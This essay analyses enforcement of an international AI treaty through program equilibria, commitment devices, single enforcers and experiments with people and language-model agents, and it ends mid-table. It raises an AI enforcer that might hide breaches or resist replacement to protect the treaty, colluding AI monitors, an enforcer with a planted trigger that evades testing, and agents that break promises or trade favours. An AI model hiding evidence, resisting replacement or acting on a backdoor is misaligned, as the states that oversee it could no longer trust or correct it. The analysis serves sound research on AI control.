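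Theorists disagree about whether delegation can change a game if the other player doesn't observe it. Kalai and colleagues cite one argument that it can't really do so, and another that it can change payoffs drastically under a stricter definition of equilibrium.

### Compliance in a single round

Kahn's machine reacts to an attack. A computer program can also react to another program before either side acts, because it can read the other's code. In the game described in *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a program instead of choosing whether to comply or breach. Each program receives the other's text as input and then outputs a move.

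Suppose A submits a program with one rule: if the other program is identical to this one, comply, and otherwise breach. The states play the treaty game once, with its payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. B can choose among these programs:

| B's program | A's move | B's move | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same program as A's | Comply | Comply | 3 |
| "Always breach" | Breach | Breach | 1 |
| "Always comply" | Breach | Comply | 0 |
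| Any other program | Breach | Either | 1 or 0 |

B does best by choosing the same program as A. The same reasoning applies to A, so both comply. A pair of programs is called a *program equilibrium* when neither side gains by switching to another program. B can no longer get the payoff of 5, because that requires breaching while A complies. Any program that breaches in this case has a different text from A's, so A's program won't comply with it. The response doesn't have to wait for a later round, so the condition on patience and detection lag no longer matters.

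Two programs that always breach are also in equilibrium, so readable code makes compliance possible but doesn't guarantee it. Tennenholtz proves a result much like the folk theorem for repeated games. Programs can sustain any average payoffs that the players could reach by randomising independently, provided each player gets at least the payoff the others could hold it down to.

### Programs that tolerate differences

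Exact matching is fragile. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), a podcast interview, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld points out that two such programs would breach against each other if one contained an extra space or stated the rule the other way round, as "if the programs differ, breach, and otherwise comply". States negotiating a treaty could avoid this at first by attaching the code to the text. But they would then have to install every update at the same moment, and two identical systems would share the same faults.

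Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, replace matching with proof. Their program complies if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will comply with it, and breaches otherwise. When two such programs meet, each seems to wait for the other, but a result in logic called Löb's theorem shows that both find the proof and comply.

- If P had a proof, each program would find it and comply, so P would be true. A proof system can establish this conditional from the code alone.
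- Löb's theorem states that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P.
- So a proof of P exists, both programs find it, and both comply.

Later work showed that this still holds when the programs search only for proofs up to a fixed, sufficiently large length. The program also never complies when the other program breaches.

In these models at least, the burden of proof that a state writes into its code can decide the outcome. Two copies of a program that complies unless it can prove the other will breach will both breach, because the same argument now yields a proof of breach. This happens even though the program looks more generous than a strict one, which breaches unless it can prove the other will comply, and resembles a presumption of innocence. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, left ten open problems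 about such programs, including what happens when the strict version meets the lenient one. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, settled that case for a specific proof system. The strict program breaches and the lenient one complies, which gives 5 points to the strict state and 0 to the other.

Proofs may be out of reach for the systems that states would actually use. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. A program could instead run the other program and observe what it does, but two programs that simply ran each other would never stop. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, prevents this by having the program comply at once with a small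 probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result. At ε = 0.05, a chain of such simulations ends after 20 runs on average. The last program in the chain complies, the one before copies it, and so on back to the start.

If ε is too large, B can take advantage of A's unconditional compliance. Suppose B's program breaches with a tiny probability x. B gains 2 points each time it breaches while A complies. But A's program now breaches with probability (1 − ε)x, and B loses 3 points each time this happens while B complies. So B gains nothing from breaching if 3(1 − ε) ≥ 2, that is, if ε is at most 1/3. (The limit is 2/3 in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022), because a lone breach there earns 4 points instead of 5.) At ε = 0.05, a program that always breaches gets only 1.2 points on average.

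According to the same note, states that write their code separately can still achieve mutual compliance. With suitable settings, the simulation program and the main proof-based programs comply with one another, even though they work quite differently. But mutual compliance fails whenever only one state uses exact matching.

Simulation becomes harder with a third state. If each program simulates the other two and ε is below one half, new simulations start faster than old ones end. A can't solve this by simulating just one of the others, chosen at random. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which A sees B breach in a simulation but can't tell whether B broke the agreement or was punishing C. They solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which places each simulation at an earlier step of an imaginary repeated game. The simulations then end, and A can see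 who breached first. With this shared sequence, simulation can sustain any possible payoffs that give each player more than the minimum the others could hold it to. Without it, simulation-based programs can't reach all the equilibria that exact matching can. Three states would therefore need a common source of random numbers that none of them could manipulate.

### The commitment folk theorem

Kalai and colleagues ask what players could achieve with a rich enough set of conditional commitments. In their model, each player chooses a device, which sets the player's move based on the other player's device. A device may not base its move on the other device's *move*, because such rules can contradict each other. In their example, two shops each promise to undercut any competitor by $50, and no pair of prices fits both promises. Two states that each promised to keep their limit on AI computing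 power 10 per cent above the other's would face the same contradiction.

The *commitment folk theorem* applies to any game with two players and finitely many moves. Kalai and colleagues prove that some set of commitment devices has equilibria that yield every combination of average payoffs the players could reach together, including by joint lottery, as long as each player gets at least the payoff the other could hold it down to. The commitments are voluntary, since each player can decline to commit and play the original game.

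The lottery lets players share something they can't divide. In one example, two players each choose whether to fight or give way. Each gets 2 if both fight and 0 if both give way. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. The players could be two states that both want to run the only large AI project a treaty allows. Each submits three things: a proposed lottery, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback move. If the proposed lotteries match, the devices add the two numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to draw the winner. Neither side can bias the draw if the other picks its number at random. A fair lottery is worth an average of 5 to each, compared with 2 if both fight. The loser would rather fight and get 2 than give way and get 0, but its device has already given way.

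Kalai and colleagues present their devices as mathematical constructs and leave open which could exist in practice. They also observe that players need a lot of coordination because there are so many equilibria, and suggest that talking beforehand would help.

### What the states would have to show each other

Tennenholtz assumes that both programs run on a shared computer. He adds that this computer doesn't need the authority to carry out the moves, but this is still a large assumption for rival states. Someone would have to guard the machine and confirm that it runs the code it received, so a retaliation pact that relied on it would already contain a small common institution.

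If each state runs its own system at home, the other has to know that the code it read is the code being run. Duclaux and colleagues consider the case where each state can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other side but makes a different move. They prove that the equilibria in which each state submits a single program then yield only the outcomes of the original game, where no code is shown. In the treaty game, that means mutual breach.

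Letting B test A's system on sample cases doesn't solve the problem, because A can install a system that behaves well on those cases and differently on all others. As Duclaux and colleagues point out, tests deter cheating only if the system can't distinguish them from real use. Partial knowledge did help in their computer experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, where programs cooperated more when they could learn more about each other. Duclaux and colleagues regard this as a danger, because AI systems meant to check each other might collude. Two retaliation systems could both ignore breaches that their governments want punished.

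Outsiders can already see some of the rules a government follows. In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld compares source code to constitutions, laws, and policies such as refusing to negotiate with terrorists. Critch and colleagues also apply their theory to institutions, but they assume that each institution can fully see the other's true operating procedures. A published law reveals much less, since a government may secretly order officials to ignore it.

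The code must also remain in force after a breach. If B's government can easily switch its system off, it is again tempted to let the matter drop, and A can count on that. B can make an override less likely by requiring several officials to agree to it, or by making the process slow. But each of these locks brings the system closer to Kahn's machine and makes it harder to stop a sanction triggered by a false alarm. For the most violent responses, a complete lock would also conflict with the understanding on military AI that Bessent described. Banning changes to the code would also strengthen the commitment, but it would prevent B from fixing known security holes.

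Disclosing how the system detects violations can also help a state evade it. A has to know what triggers the sanction, or the threat can't guide its behaviour. But if A can read the detection code and learns that B acts when the estimated probability of a violation reaches 90 per cent, it can try different disguises until one keeps the estimate at 89. Simulation makes this easier because it requires giving A a working copy of B's system, which A can use to test each disguise. Oesterheld says that trading firms usually hide their algorithms from competitors because one firm's gain is roughly another's loss. Treaty partners share more interests than trading firms do, but they are still rivals.

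B could publish its schedule of sanctions and keep its detection methods secret. A could then check that a finding of breach leads to the promised sanction, but would have to trust B's findings. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* examines devices that release private information only on conditions set beforehand. In some of its examples, conditional release allows efficient outcomes that unconditional disclosure does not. These results are mathematical, and an actual treaty would still need a way to check that the released information is true.

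### Refusing one's own breaches

In these models, a program's output is the state's move. This is only partly true of a retaliation pact, because B's system controls B's sanctions, but officials and engineers decide whether B starts a secret training run. A can therefore learn from B's code how B would respond to a breach, but not whether B will comply.

*Treaty-Following AI* addresses the second question by proposing AI agents that carry out a state's instructions except where doing so would violate a designated treaty. If such an agent managed A's data centres, it would refuse to start a training run that A had not declared. The article describes this as a verifiable and self-executing commitment, if the technical and legal obstacles can be overcome. The method is meant to reduce the need for intrusive monitoring and prevent agents from exploiting loopholes.

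A retaliation system removes doubt about whether a state will punish others. A treaty-following agent removes doubt only about whether that agent will help its own state cheat, so A could still start the forbidden run with human engineers or a different AI. A's officials could also deceive the agent by telling it that the site is for weather forecasting, and it may then approve the run in good faith. B would therefore have to verify that A's agents follow the treaty, that A has no others for the forbidden work, and that the agents get accurate information. Checking a retaliation system is also hard, but A has to verify only the system that B wants it to know about, whereas A has no reason to reveal a hidden way of cheating to B.

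Mistakes by the two kinds of system also harm different parties. A treaty-following agent that misreads the treaty may refuse a lawful order, which harms its own state. When a retaliation system makes a mistake, it harms another state, which may respond. Treaty-following agents are therefore the safer place to start, although they can't deter a state that doesn't use them. The two could also work together. If every agent that could run a large training project followed the treaty, a retaliation system would only have to deal with attempts to bypass those agents. The article also describes treaties that compel agents to act, and mentions mutual defence commitments. An agent required to impose sanctions would itself be part of a retaliation pact.

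### Racing to commit

Commitment can also enforce an unfair bargain. Suppose A publishes its program first, and B can read it before choosing its own. A's program will comply 60 per cent of the time if B's program always complies, and will always breach otherwise. B accepts because it then gets 1.8 points on average (3 when A complies and 0 when A breaches), compared with at most 1 if it refuses. A averages 3.8 points, more than the 3 it would get if both always complied. A could demand even more, because B still does better to accept as long as A complies more than a third of the time. Near that limit, A averages about 4.3 points.

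B can make the same demand of A. If both publish such programs at once, neither program accepts the other's demand, so both states breach and get 1 point each. Each state therefore wants to commit first and make sure the other knows. Kahn illustrated this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window, but if both do so, they crash.

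Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, described this as the *commitment races* problem in 2019. Players who rush to commit first are more likely to make incompatible demands, because they have not yet learned much about each other or thought through the consequences. AI could shorten the race, since a state can deploy a program faster than it can negotiate a treaty. It is unclear whether governments would bind themselves so quickly. They might well prefer to keep their options open, as they usually do.

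B could defend itself by committing to reject any program that demands more than an equal share. That works only if A learns of B's commitment before making its own, so B also has to try to commit first. A treaty can remove the advantage of going first by having both commitments take effect at the same time, and only if both states have adopted the same text. If the states prefer different versions but both would accept either one over no treaty, they could draw lots, as Kalai and colleagues suggest. But these remedies come too late if A switched on its system before the talks began, because its negotiators can then truthfully say that they no longer control the demand.

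## How a single enforcer works and what keeps it honest

With a single enforcer, states would not have to race to commit, because they would all give one body the power to punish under rules they had agreed together. But the enforcer may choose not to impose sanctions if it finds doing so burdensome or dangerous. In *Sustaining Cooperation*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2020) model an enforcer that has its own interests and punishes only if it gains by doing so. They compare a group that has such an enforcer with a group whose members can only stop cooperating with each other. Their examples are medieval traders, ranchers and police forces, so applying the results to states is an extrapolation.

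### The model with and without an enforcer

The group has k + 1 members. In each round, every member chooses a level of cooperation x, which means it gives up x and each of the others gains f(x). In a treaty on AI, x could be the value of the training runs that a state gives up, and f(x) the safety that this brings to each other state. f(x) grows with x, but more and more slowly. Members can cooperate to any degree, whereas states in the treaty game could only comply or breach, so the question is how much cooperation the group can sustain.

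Without an enforcer, the members can do no better than the grim trigger, under which they all stop for good as soon as one of them gives less than its share. The highest level of cooperation that this sustains, x̂, solves

x̂ = δk f(x̂).

A member that stops cooperating saves x̂ in every round but loses what the k others gave it, worth k f(x̂) a round. The factor δ appears because the loss starts one round later than the saving.

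In the other version, one member stops contributing to the cooperation and specialises in punishment, but still benefits from what the remaining k members do. After seeing everyone's choices, it can spend y on punishing a member, which lowers that member's payoff by g(y). The function g describes how effective enforcement is, taking into account the enforcer's whole cost and risk in investigating, catching and punishing an offender.

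Suppose the group follows this rule. If a member shirks, the enforcer punishes it once, and everyone cooperates again in the next round. If the enforcer lets the offence pass, all cooperation ends for good. The highest levels of cooperation and punishment under this rule, x* and y*, solve

x* = g(y*)

y* = (δ / (1 − δ)) k f(x*).

The first equation sets the punishment exactly equal to what an offender saved by shirking. The members discipline the enforcer by threatening to stop cooperating altogether. The second equation therefore limits what the enforcer will spend on punishment to at most what it would lose if cooperation ended, which is the benefit it gets from k members in every later round.

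Patience matters only through its effect on the enforcer. The enforcer bears the burden of a punishment once and keeps the benefits for ever, hence the division by 1 − δ, whereas a member under the grim trigger bears the burden of cooperating in every round. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that a group with an enforcer can sustain more cooperation than one without if players are patient enough, the group is large enough, or punishment is effective enough.

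### Why one punishment can be enough

The group may not deter offenders better by combining the two penalties, so that the enforcer punishes and the other members also stop cooperating for a while. The enforcer punishes only to keep future cooperation going. If the members are about to withdraw some of it anyway, the enforcer has less to protect and will spend less on the punishment.

Which effect is larger depends on g. When another member's withdrawal takes one unit of benefit from the offender, the enforcer also loses one unit, because both benefit from the same cooperation, and it then spends one unit less on punishment. If each unit of spending does more than one unit of harm, the offender ends up better off and the group has weakened its own deterrent. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that in this case the best arrangement leaves punishment to the enforcer alone, which should punish each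 offence only once. Spreading the punishment over several rounds doesn't help, because an offender still being punished for the first offence has less reason to return to full cooperation.

If a unit of spending does less than one unit of harm, the members should withdraw cooperation as well. The best way to do this resembles the penance in Farrell and Maskin's prisoner's dilemma. After the enforcer's punishment, the offender cooperates fully for one round while the others give less or nothing, and then everyone returns to normal. If the others give nothing, the equations become

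x = g(y) + δ(k − 1) f(x)

y = [δk / (1 − δ) − δ(k − 1)] f(x).

The offender now also loses one round of benefits from the k − 1 other members, and the enforcer's stake shrinks by the same amount. If the members can exclude the offender alone, exclusion replaces penance. Under an AI treaty, members could probably withhold some benefits from the offender alone, but not others. B and C can stop selling chips to A without making each other less safe, but resuming dangerous training to punish A would put everyone at risk.

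Acemoglu and Wolitzky also study large groups whose members, unlike those discussed so far, see only part of what happens. One-time punishment still sustains more cooperation than a general withdrawal of cooperation does, provided that punishment is effective enough or the players are patient enough. One-time punishment is also the best of a broad class of arrangements when the enforcer sees everything and members see only their current partners' latest dealings. When members know more than the enforcer, the group can sometimes do better by punishing repeat offenders harder, though in the paper's example this raises cooperation only from 493.827 to 493.830.

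An enforcer with meters in every data centre would have the advantage of knowing more than the states do. But the states can punish the enforcer for inaction only if they learn that it let an offence pass. If B and C know nothing about A's undeclared run except what the enforcer tells them, it risks no punishment by staying silent. B and C would need some independent evidence, even if it were much poorer than the enforcer's.

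### An illustration with three states

As an illustration, suppose there are three states, so that k = 2, with δ = 0.6 and f(x) = x / (1 + x). The ideal level of cooperation is about 0.41. At that level, a state that cooperated slightly more would lose as much as the other two together would gain.

Without an enforcer, the equation is x̂ = 1.2x̂ / (1 + x̂), which gives 0.2, less than half the ideal.

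Now let one state become the enforcer, and let g(y) = y, so that each unit it spends does one unit of harm. (This is a limiting case, because the model assumes that each additional unit does less harm than the last.) The two equations combine to x* = 3x* / (1 + x*), which gives x* = 2. That is much more cooperation than the group wants, so the group can settle on 0.41. The enforcer must then be willing to spend 0.41 on punishing an offender, and it is, because it would otherwise lose future benefits worth 0.88.

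If punishment is less effective, with g(y) = 0.4y, one punishment alone sustains only 0.2, the same as having no enforcer. Adding one round of withdrawal reduces the enforcer's stake from 3f(x) to 2.4f(x), so the most harm it is willing to do falls from 1.2f(x) to 0.96f(x). But the offender also loses 0.6f(x) because the other state withdraws. The offender can then lose up to 1.56f(x) in total, and the group can sustain up to 0.56.

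| Arrangement | Highest sustainable level (ideal: 0.41) |
|---|---|
| No enforcer | 0.2 |
| Enforcer with g(y) = 0.4y, one punishment | 0.2 |
| The same, plus one round of withdrawal | 0.56 |
| Enforcer with g(y) = y, one punishment | 2 |

An enforcer can leave the group worse off even when the other states cooperate more. Without an enforcer, three states cooperate at 0.2, and their net gains total 0.40 a round. With one state as the enforcer, the other two cooperate at 0.41, but the total is only 0.34 because the enforcer stops contributing. The enforcer gains 0.59 a round, while each of the other two loses 0.12. They can't leave in the model, but real states in that position would have strong reason to.

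Acemoglu and Wolitzky account for the loss of a contributor. They find that when cooperation stays below the ideal, the group is better off without an enforcer if even the first unit of spending does at most (1 − δ) / (1 + δk) units of harm. This limit is about 0.18 in the illustration.

### What changes when the enforcer is an AI

An AI enforcer can do the punishing without taking the place of a state, so all three states in the illustration can go on cooperating. Each can then gain 0.17 a round at the ideal level, compared with 0.13 without an enforcer. The treaty is worth policing as long as running the machine reduces each state's gain by less than about 0.04 a round.

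AI may also make punishment more effective in the model's sense, since g includes the cost of investigating. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that letting an enforcer watch more interactions at once has the same effect as improving g, which they suggest is one reason modern societies rely on specialised enforcers. An AI system that read the meters of a thousand data centres would be an extreme case, if the states let it install the meters.

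The larger change is in whether the enforcer will act. With g(y) = 0.4y, the enforcer must spend about 1.04 on a punishment to deter a state at the ideal level. The enforcer in the illustration has only 0.88 at stake, so it would not punish the offence. An AI programmed to punish would still do so, provided the states had given it the means. The second equation then no longer limits y, and states will comply if the sanction harms them at least as much as a breach benefits them. Their patience matters only if the sanction comes late. With a detection lag of L rounds, the harm has to be 1/δ^L times as large, or about 4.6 times for a three-round lag at δ = 0.6.

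But the condition in the second equation also gave the enforcer a reason to be honest. Besides failing to punish, an enforcer can do worse by taking bribes or using its powers to extort money from the members. Acemoglu and Wolitzky argue that the same threat deters both failure to punish and this abuse, as long as the members can observe them equally easily. The threat is that the members will stop cooperating and the enforcer will lose its own benefits. A programmed enforcer may lose nothing when cooperation ends, in which case the threat would not deter it.

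Suppose a flaw in the enforcer's code, or tampering by A's engineers, makes it overlook A's undeclared runs. B and C can threaten to end the treaty, but the enforcer is a program with no stake in the treaty, so the threat won't change its output. They have to find and repair the fault, or switch the program off. An AI enforcer's honesty therefore depends mainly on how people build, test and supervise it.

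The states could try to give the AI a stake, for example by training it to value the treaty's survival. That might restore the incentive in the model, but it could also create a bad one. If exposing a serious breach by A would probably destroy the treaty, the AI would have a reason to hide the breach. It might also resist being replaced. Nobody has tested an enforcer of this kind, so both dangers are conjecture.

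It may be safer if people, rather than the AI, have something to lose. In one extension of their model, Acemoglu and Wolitzky arrange enforcers in a hierarchy. Each level punishes the level below for failing to act, and only the top level is kept honest by the threat that the whole group will stop cooperating. In a treaty, the AI could be at the bottom, under human inspectors who can correct or replace it. The member states could discipline the inspectors by cutting their budget or leaving the treaty. This works only if the inspectors can tell when the AI has made a mistake, which may be difficult if the states chose an AI because people can't review the evidence fast enough.

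If each state has paid a large deposit, the enforcer can punish a breach by keeping the money, losing almost nothing itself. It is then unlikely to hold back, but it might be too eager to punish, because it profits from every finding of breach. The AI has no use for the money, but the organisation that runs it may. Giving the deposit to B and C would give them a reason to want A convicted. The treaty could avoid both problems by having the enforcer destroy the money or spend it on something that benefits all the parties, including A.

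### Keeping an AI enforcer to its purpose

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) gives the most detailed account of how an AI institution might stay loyal to a purpose. It assumes AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. It argues that such AI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, such as a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction. It also suggests that rival powers could solve their commitment problems by designing AI systems around a compromise and giving them the military means to enforce it. This would be a very strong form of single enforcer.

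The argument is about feasibility, and it depends on solving the *alignment problem*, which means learning to build AI systems that reliably pursue the goals people intend. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has solved it, and they are less sure of this step than of most others. They think a long-lived institution would need to solve only an easier version of the problem, because its AI wouldn't have to be much more capable than people. The AI also wouldn't have to compete with less carefully built systems if the institution could prevent their use. An enforcer for an AI treaty might not have these advantages, since it would have to detect secret projects that could be more advanced than it is.

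The founders' first problem is how to preserve the treaty's purpose, since a written text can't settle questions they never considered. Finnveden and colleagues propose storing that purpose in an AI system that has discussed many borderline cases with the founders. For each new dispute, the institution starts a fresh copy of this judge, whose views have had no time to drift, and tells it only what it needs to know. To check that the ruling doesn't depend on how the case is presented, the institution starts several copies and gives them the evidence in different orders. If A claimed that its undeclared run was a weather forecast, one copy might see the power readings first and another might see A's explanation first. If the copies disagreed, the parties would know that the case was unclear.

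Everyday monitoring needs systems that learn and remember, which could gradually change them. The institution could reset them often to a version it had tested thoroughly. Where a task requires a long memory, copies that have seen less of the material could supervise the system and block anything dangerous. Majority votes among many copies would remove random errors, but not a fault that all the copies share.

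The institution would also test its systems in simulated emergencies. A tester as capable as the system under test should notice any clue that might reveal the simulation. But a system could still behave well in every test and badly when it receives one special input that the testers can't produce, such as the factors of an extremely large number. This is a particular danger for a treaty, because A's engineers could plant such a trigger while helping to build the enforcer and use it years later. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising a system closely whenever it receives a kind of input that nobody could test, and using tools that let people or other AIs inspect its internal computations. They think it more likely than not that a well-funded institution could eventually build AI that is transparent enough for this.

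These methods keep the AI loyal to the institution, which also supplies the testers. Treaty parties don't trust each other enough for B to accept a test by A's experts. Each state would therefore need its own testers with full access to the enforcer, or at least a say in choosing the testers. That access would also help a state find ways to deceive the enforcer, much as reading B's detection code would help A under a retaliation pact.

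Finnveden and colleagues tend to favour a central source of interpretation for a large institution's complex goals. If each part interpreted the goals for itself, their interpretations could slowly diverge and bring the parts into conflict. But a mistake at the centre affects the whole institution. They would reduce this risk by having several interpreters settle their differences before anyone acts, a step that a retaliation pact lacks.

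The argument that the institution could protect itself from outsiders relies on strong assumptions. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden and colleagues, describes an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, set up by a large majority of the world's powers. It could store copies of itself all over the world and watch anyone who might threaten it. An enforcer that holds only some deposits and chip keys has no such protection, and a large state could stop obeying it. States that don't want to create a world power therefore can't count on the extreme stability that the paper describes.

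### Rules that nobody can change

Stability is also a danger. Finnveden and colleagues warn that a very stable institution could be an existential risk if its founders chose its values badly and made them too rigid. An institution determined to avoid any change in its values could refuse to consider new arguments, or even stop technological progress to avoid questions its founders hadn't answered. In an AI treaty, even a simple limit on the size of training runs could cause trouble. If better algorithms later make small runs dangerous, an enforcer that can't revise the limit will allow them, and it may go on punishing large runs that have become harmless.

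*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) shows a small version of this problem. Six AI agents, all running on GPT-OSS-120B, played a *public goods game*. In each round, a player can contribute to a shared pool, which the experimenters multiply and divide equally. Everyone gains if all contribute, but each player does best by contributing nothing. In some runs the agents voted on their own rules. In others they had to contribute everything and punish anyone who didn't, under fixed rules that a search program had found beforehand.

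With the pool multiplied by 1.5, the fixed rules did best, scoring 0.47 on a combined measure of productivity, survival and harm, against 0.38 for the agents' own rules. The experimenters then lowered the multiplier to 0.75, so that every contribution destroyed value. The fixed rules still forced the agents to contribute and scored 0.48, below the agents' own rules (0.54) and no rules (0.51). Niranjani and colleagues ran each condition ten times with a single model. Their experiment illustrates how rigid rules can fail, but it didn't measure how often an actual treaty would face such a change.

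Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist change from all but a few approved sources, such as a vote. The parties to a treaty could keep the power to amend the enforcer's rules and require it to obey the amended version. They would have to decide how many of them must agree. If a single state can stop or rewrite the enforcer, A will do so when it is caught, but if every state must agree, A can block the repair of a fault that favours it. An expiry date would avoid some of this difficulty, since the enforcer would lose its powers unless the parties renewed them, but any party could then end the arrangement by refusing to renew.

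### Experiments with people

Experimenters have tested parts of this theory on people, usually with small sums of money. Two early studies, *Covenants with and without a Sword* by Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) and *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* by Fehr and Gächter (2000), found that participants will pay to punish those who take too much or give too little. In Fehr and Gächter's public goods game, this punishment kept contributions up without a central authority. In the 1992 study, participants shared a common resource, and groups did best when they could also talk and choose their own sanctions.

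Both results support the idea behind a retaliation pact, but *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Good Games* (Nikiforakis, 2008) shows a weakness. When participants could strike back at whoever had punished them, people became less willing to punish because they feared revenge, and cooperation broke down. A's system strikes back in the same way when it treats B's lawful sanction as a breach. One argument for a single enforcer is that an offender can't easily take revenge on it, although this is less true if the enforcer depends on the offender for money or access.

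*An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012) compared the two systems. Groups of five played a public goods game in which each player could contribute €0.50, and the experimenters multiplied the total contributions by 3.1. A player could also stay out and receive a safe €0.40. Under *peer punishment*, players first saw who had contributed and could then pay €0.50 to fine each non-contributor €1. Under *pool punishment*, they decided in advance whether to pay €0.50 for a "police". Each payment added €1 to the fine for every non-contributor, and players lost the €0.50 even if there was nobody to punish.

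In eight groups, both kinds of punishment were available. For the first ten rounds of the main game, players who contributed but didn't pay to punish others faced no penalty. For the remaining fifteen, punishment applied to them too. This change made the police far more popular. In the last ten rounds, a majority chose the police 87.5 per cent of the time on average, and peer punishment had almost disappeared.

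The police made cooperation stable but expensive. When everyone contributes and pays for the police, each player earns €0.55 per round, compared with €1.05 if everyone contributes and nobody has to pay for punishment. In the groups that had only the police, average earnings fell by roughly a third, to about €0.51, once punishment also hit non-payers. Traulsen and colleagues remark that these groups would have done better to switch to peer punishment. But no player could change this alone, because anyone who stopped paying for the police saved €0.50 and faced a fine of €1 from each of the others who still paid, up to €4 in total.

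This resembles the position of a state that wants to leave a treaty whose enforcer punishes leaving. It also suggests that a common enforcer needs a way to make its members pay, since groups that had only the police rarely used it when non-payers faced no penalty. In *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders*, Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu (2017) hypothesise that a central system will sustain cooperation better if it punishes those who don't fund it before those who don't contribute, because it is then more likely to have enough money to punish both. For a treaty, this would mean pursuing unpaid dues before undeclared training runs.

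The experiment is a limited guide to enforcement between states. Traulsen and colleagues deliberately made the police expensive to see whether people would choose a stable system over an efficient one, so the size of the loss is weak evidence about real institutions. The police were also only a rule in the experimenters' software, which never made mistakes, took bribes or refused to act, so the experiment can't show what keeps an enforcer honest. The players were equally strong and risked a few euros, whereas a great power can resist a sanction and may have much more to lose.

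### Experiments with AI agents

Since 2025, several groups have run similar games with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. These experiments are closer to the subject in one way, because AI systems would do the watching and punishing under either design. But the experiments are a poor guide to how governments would behave, and different models behave very differently.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven AI agents chose in each of 15 rounds between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and a group without sanctions. In a similar earlier experiment, people had gradually moved to the group with sanctions. Agents running on Meta's Llama 3.3 chose that group 99.6 per cent of the time and contributed an average of 18.7 of their 20 tokens, about as much as people did. Agents running on OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained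 to reason at length before it answers, chose it only 28 per cent of the time and contributed an average of 5.4 tokens.

Joining the group with sanctions didn't guarantee cooperation. One version of o3-mini, another reasoning model, always joined but contributed only 11.1 tokens. People punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave, while none of the models punished more often than it rewarded. The experiments took place in early 2025, and two of the models had only one run each, so the gap between reasoning models and others may not hold for newer systems. The members also sanctioned each other, with no central enforcer.

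In another public goods game, the threat of punishment did not make AI agents contribute more. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that people's contributions in the final round rose by about 12 tokens once punishment was possible, while the AI agents' fell by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. The agents showed almost no sign of revenge, which would be welcome in a retaliation pact. But retaliation pacts and single enforcers both rely on deterrence. If a government let a system like these decide about a training run, a threatened sanction might not affect what it decides.

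Agents may also be reluctant to create such threats. Niranjani and colleagues let agents write their own rules in 30 runs across three games, and the agents never proposed that members pay to punish each other. They did propose other penalties, such as a 5 per cent charge for contributing too little. Niranjani and colleagues believe self-governing groups are generally unwilling to impose sanctions on their own members, but all the agents ran on one model, so that model's training could explain the result equally well.

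*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a test of a single enforcer. Five AI agents played a public goods game, and in some runs one of them was a manager who saw what each had contributed and could punish or reward them. When all five ran on xAI's Grok 3, agents contributed something in 16 per cent of decisions without a manager and in 100 per cent with one. With Alibaba's Qwen Plus, that figure rose from zero to between 56 and 76 per cent, though the agents went on breaking their promises.

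Seyedin and colleagues credit the manager with this change, but agents in the managed groups could also talk to each other, while agents in the comparison groups could not. Talking alone raised Grok's figure to 95 per cent and Qwen's to 62 per cent, so the manager may have added little. Groups that mixed different models give a cleaner test, because they could talk both with and without a manager. At least 99 per cent of their decisions were cooperative with a manager. Without one, that share fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in every mixture that included Qwen, but by only half a point in the one that didn't. The enforcer seems to have helped mainly where some members would otherwise have cheated.

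The same experiment also varied the manager's salary. When the post was unpaid, only agents running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and on Qwen offered each other private deals. With a salary of five tokens a round, agents on every model except OpenAI's GPT-4o did so, trading favours for votes in the election of the manager. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, the enforcer does its job because it receives a share of the benefits. In the experiment, the salary instead led agents to bargain for the post, probably because the manager received it whether or not it punished anyone. If a treaty pays the people who supervise an AI enforcer, it should at least make their pay depend on how well they supervise it.

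## False alarms and how they spread

Both a single enforcer and a retaliation pact will sometimes accuse a state that has complied, even if good supervision keeps the enforcer honest and readable code makes the pact credible. When B's system mistook A's weather forecast for a training run, B stopped declaring its own runs, which looked like a breach to A. Much of the harm from a false alarm depends on the rule A's system then uses to respond.

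### One mistake between two strict systems

Under *tit-for-tat*, the simplest rule of reciprocity, a system complies in the first round and then copies the other side's last move. Grim (1996) recalls in *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma* that tit-for-tat won both tournaments in which the political scientist Robert Axelrod had computer programs play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. But those programs always had accurate information about each other's moves.

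Suppose A and B both follow tit-for-tat in the treaty game, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In round 1, B's system wrongly records A's compliance as a breach.

| Round | A | B | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complies | Complies, but records a breach by A | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Complies | Breaches, as a sanction | 0 | 5 |
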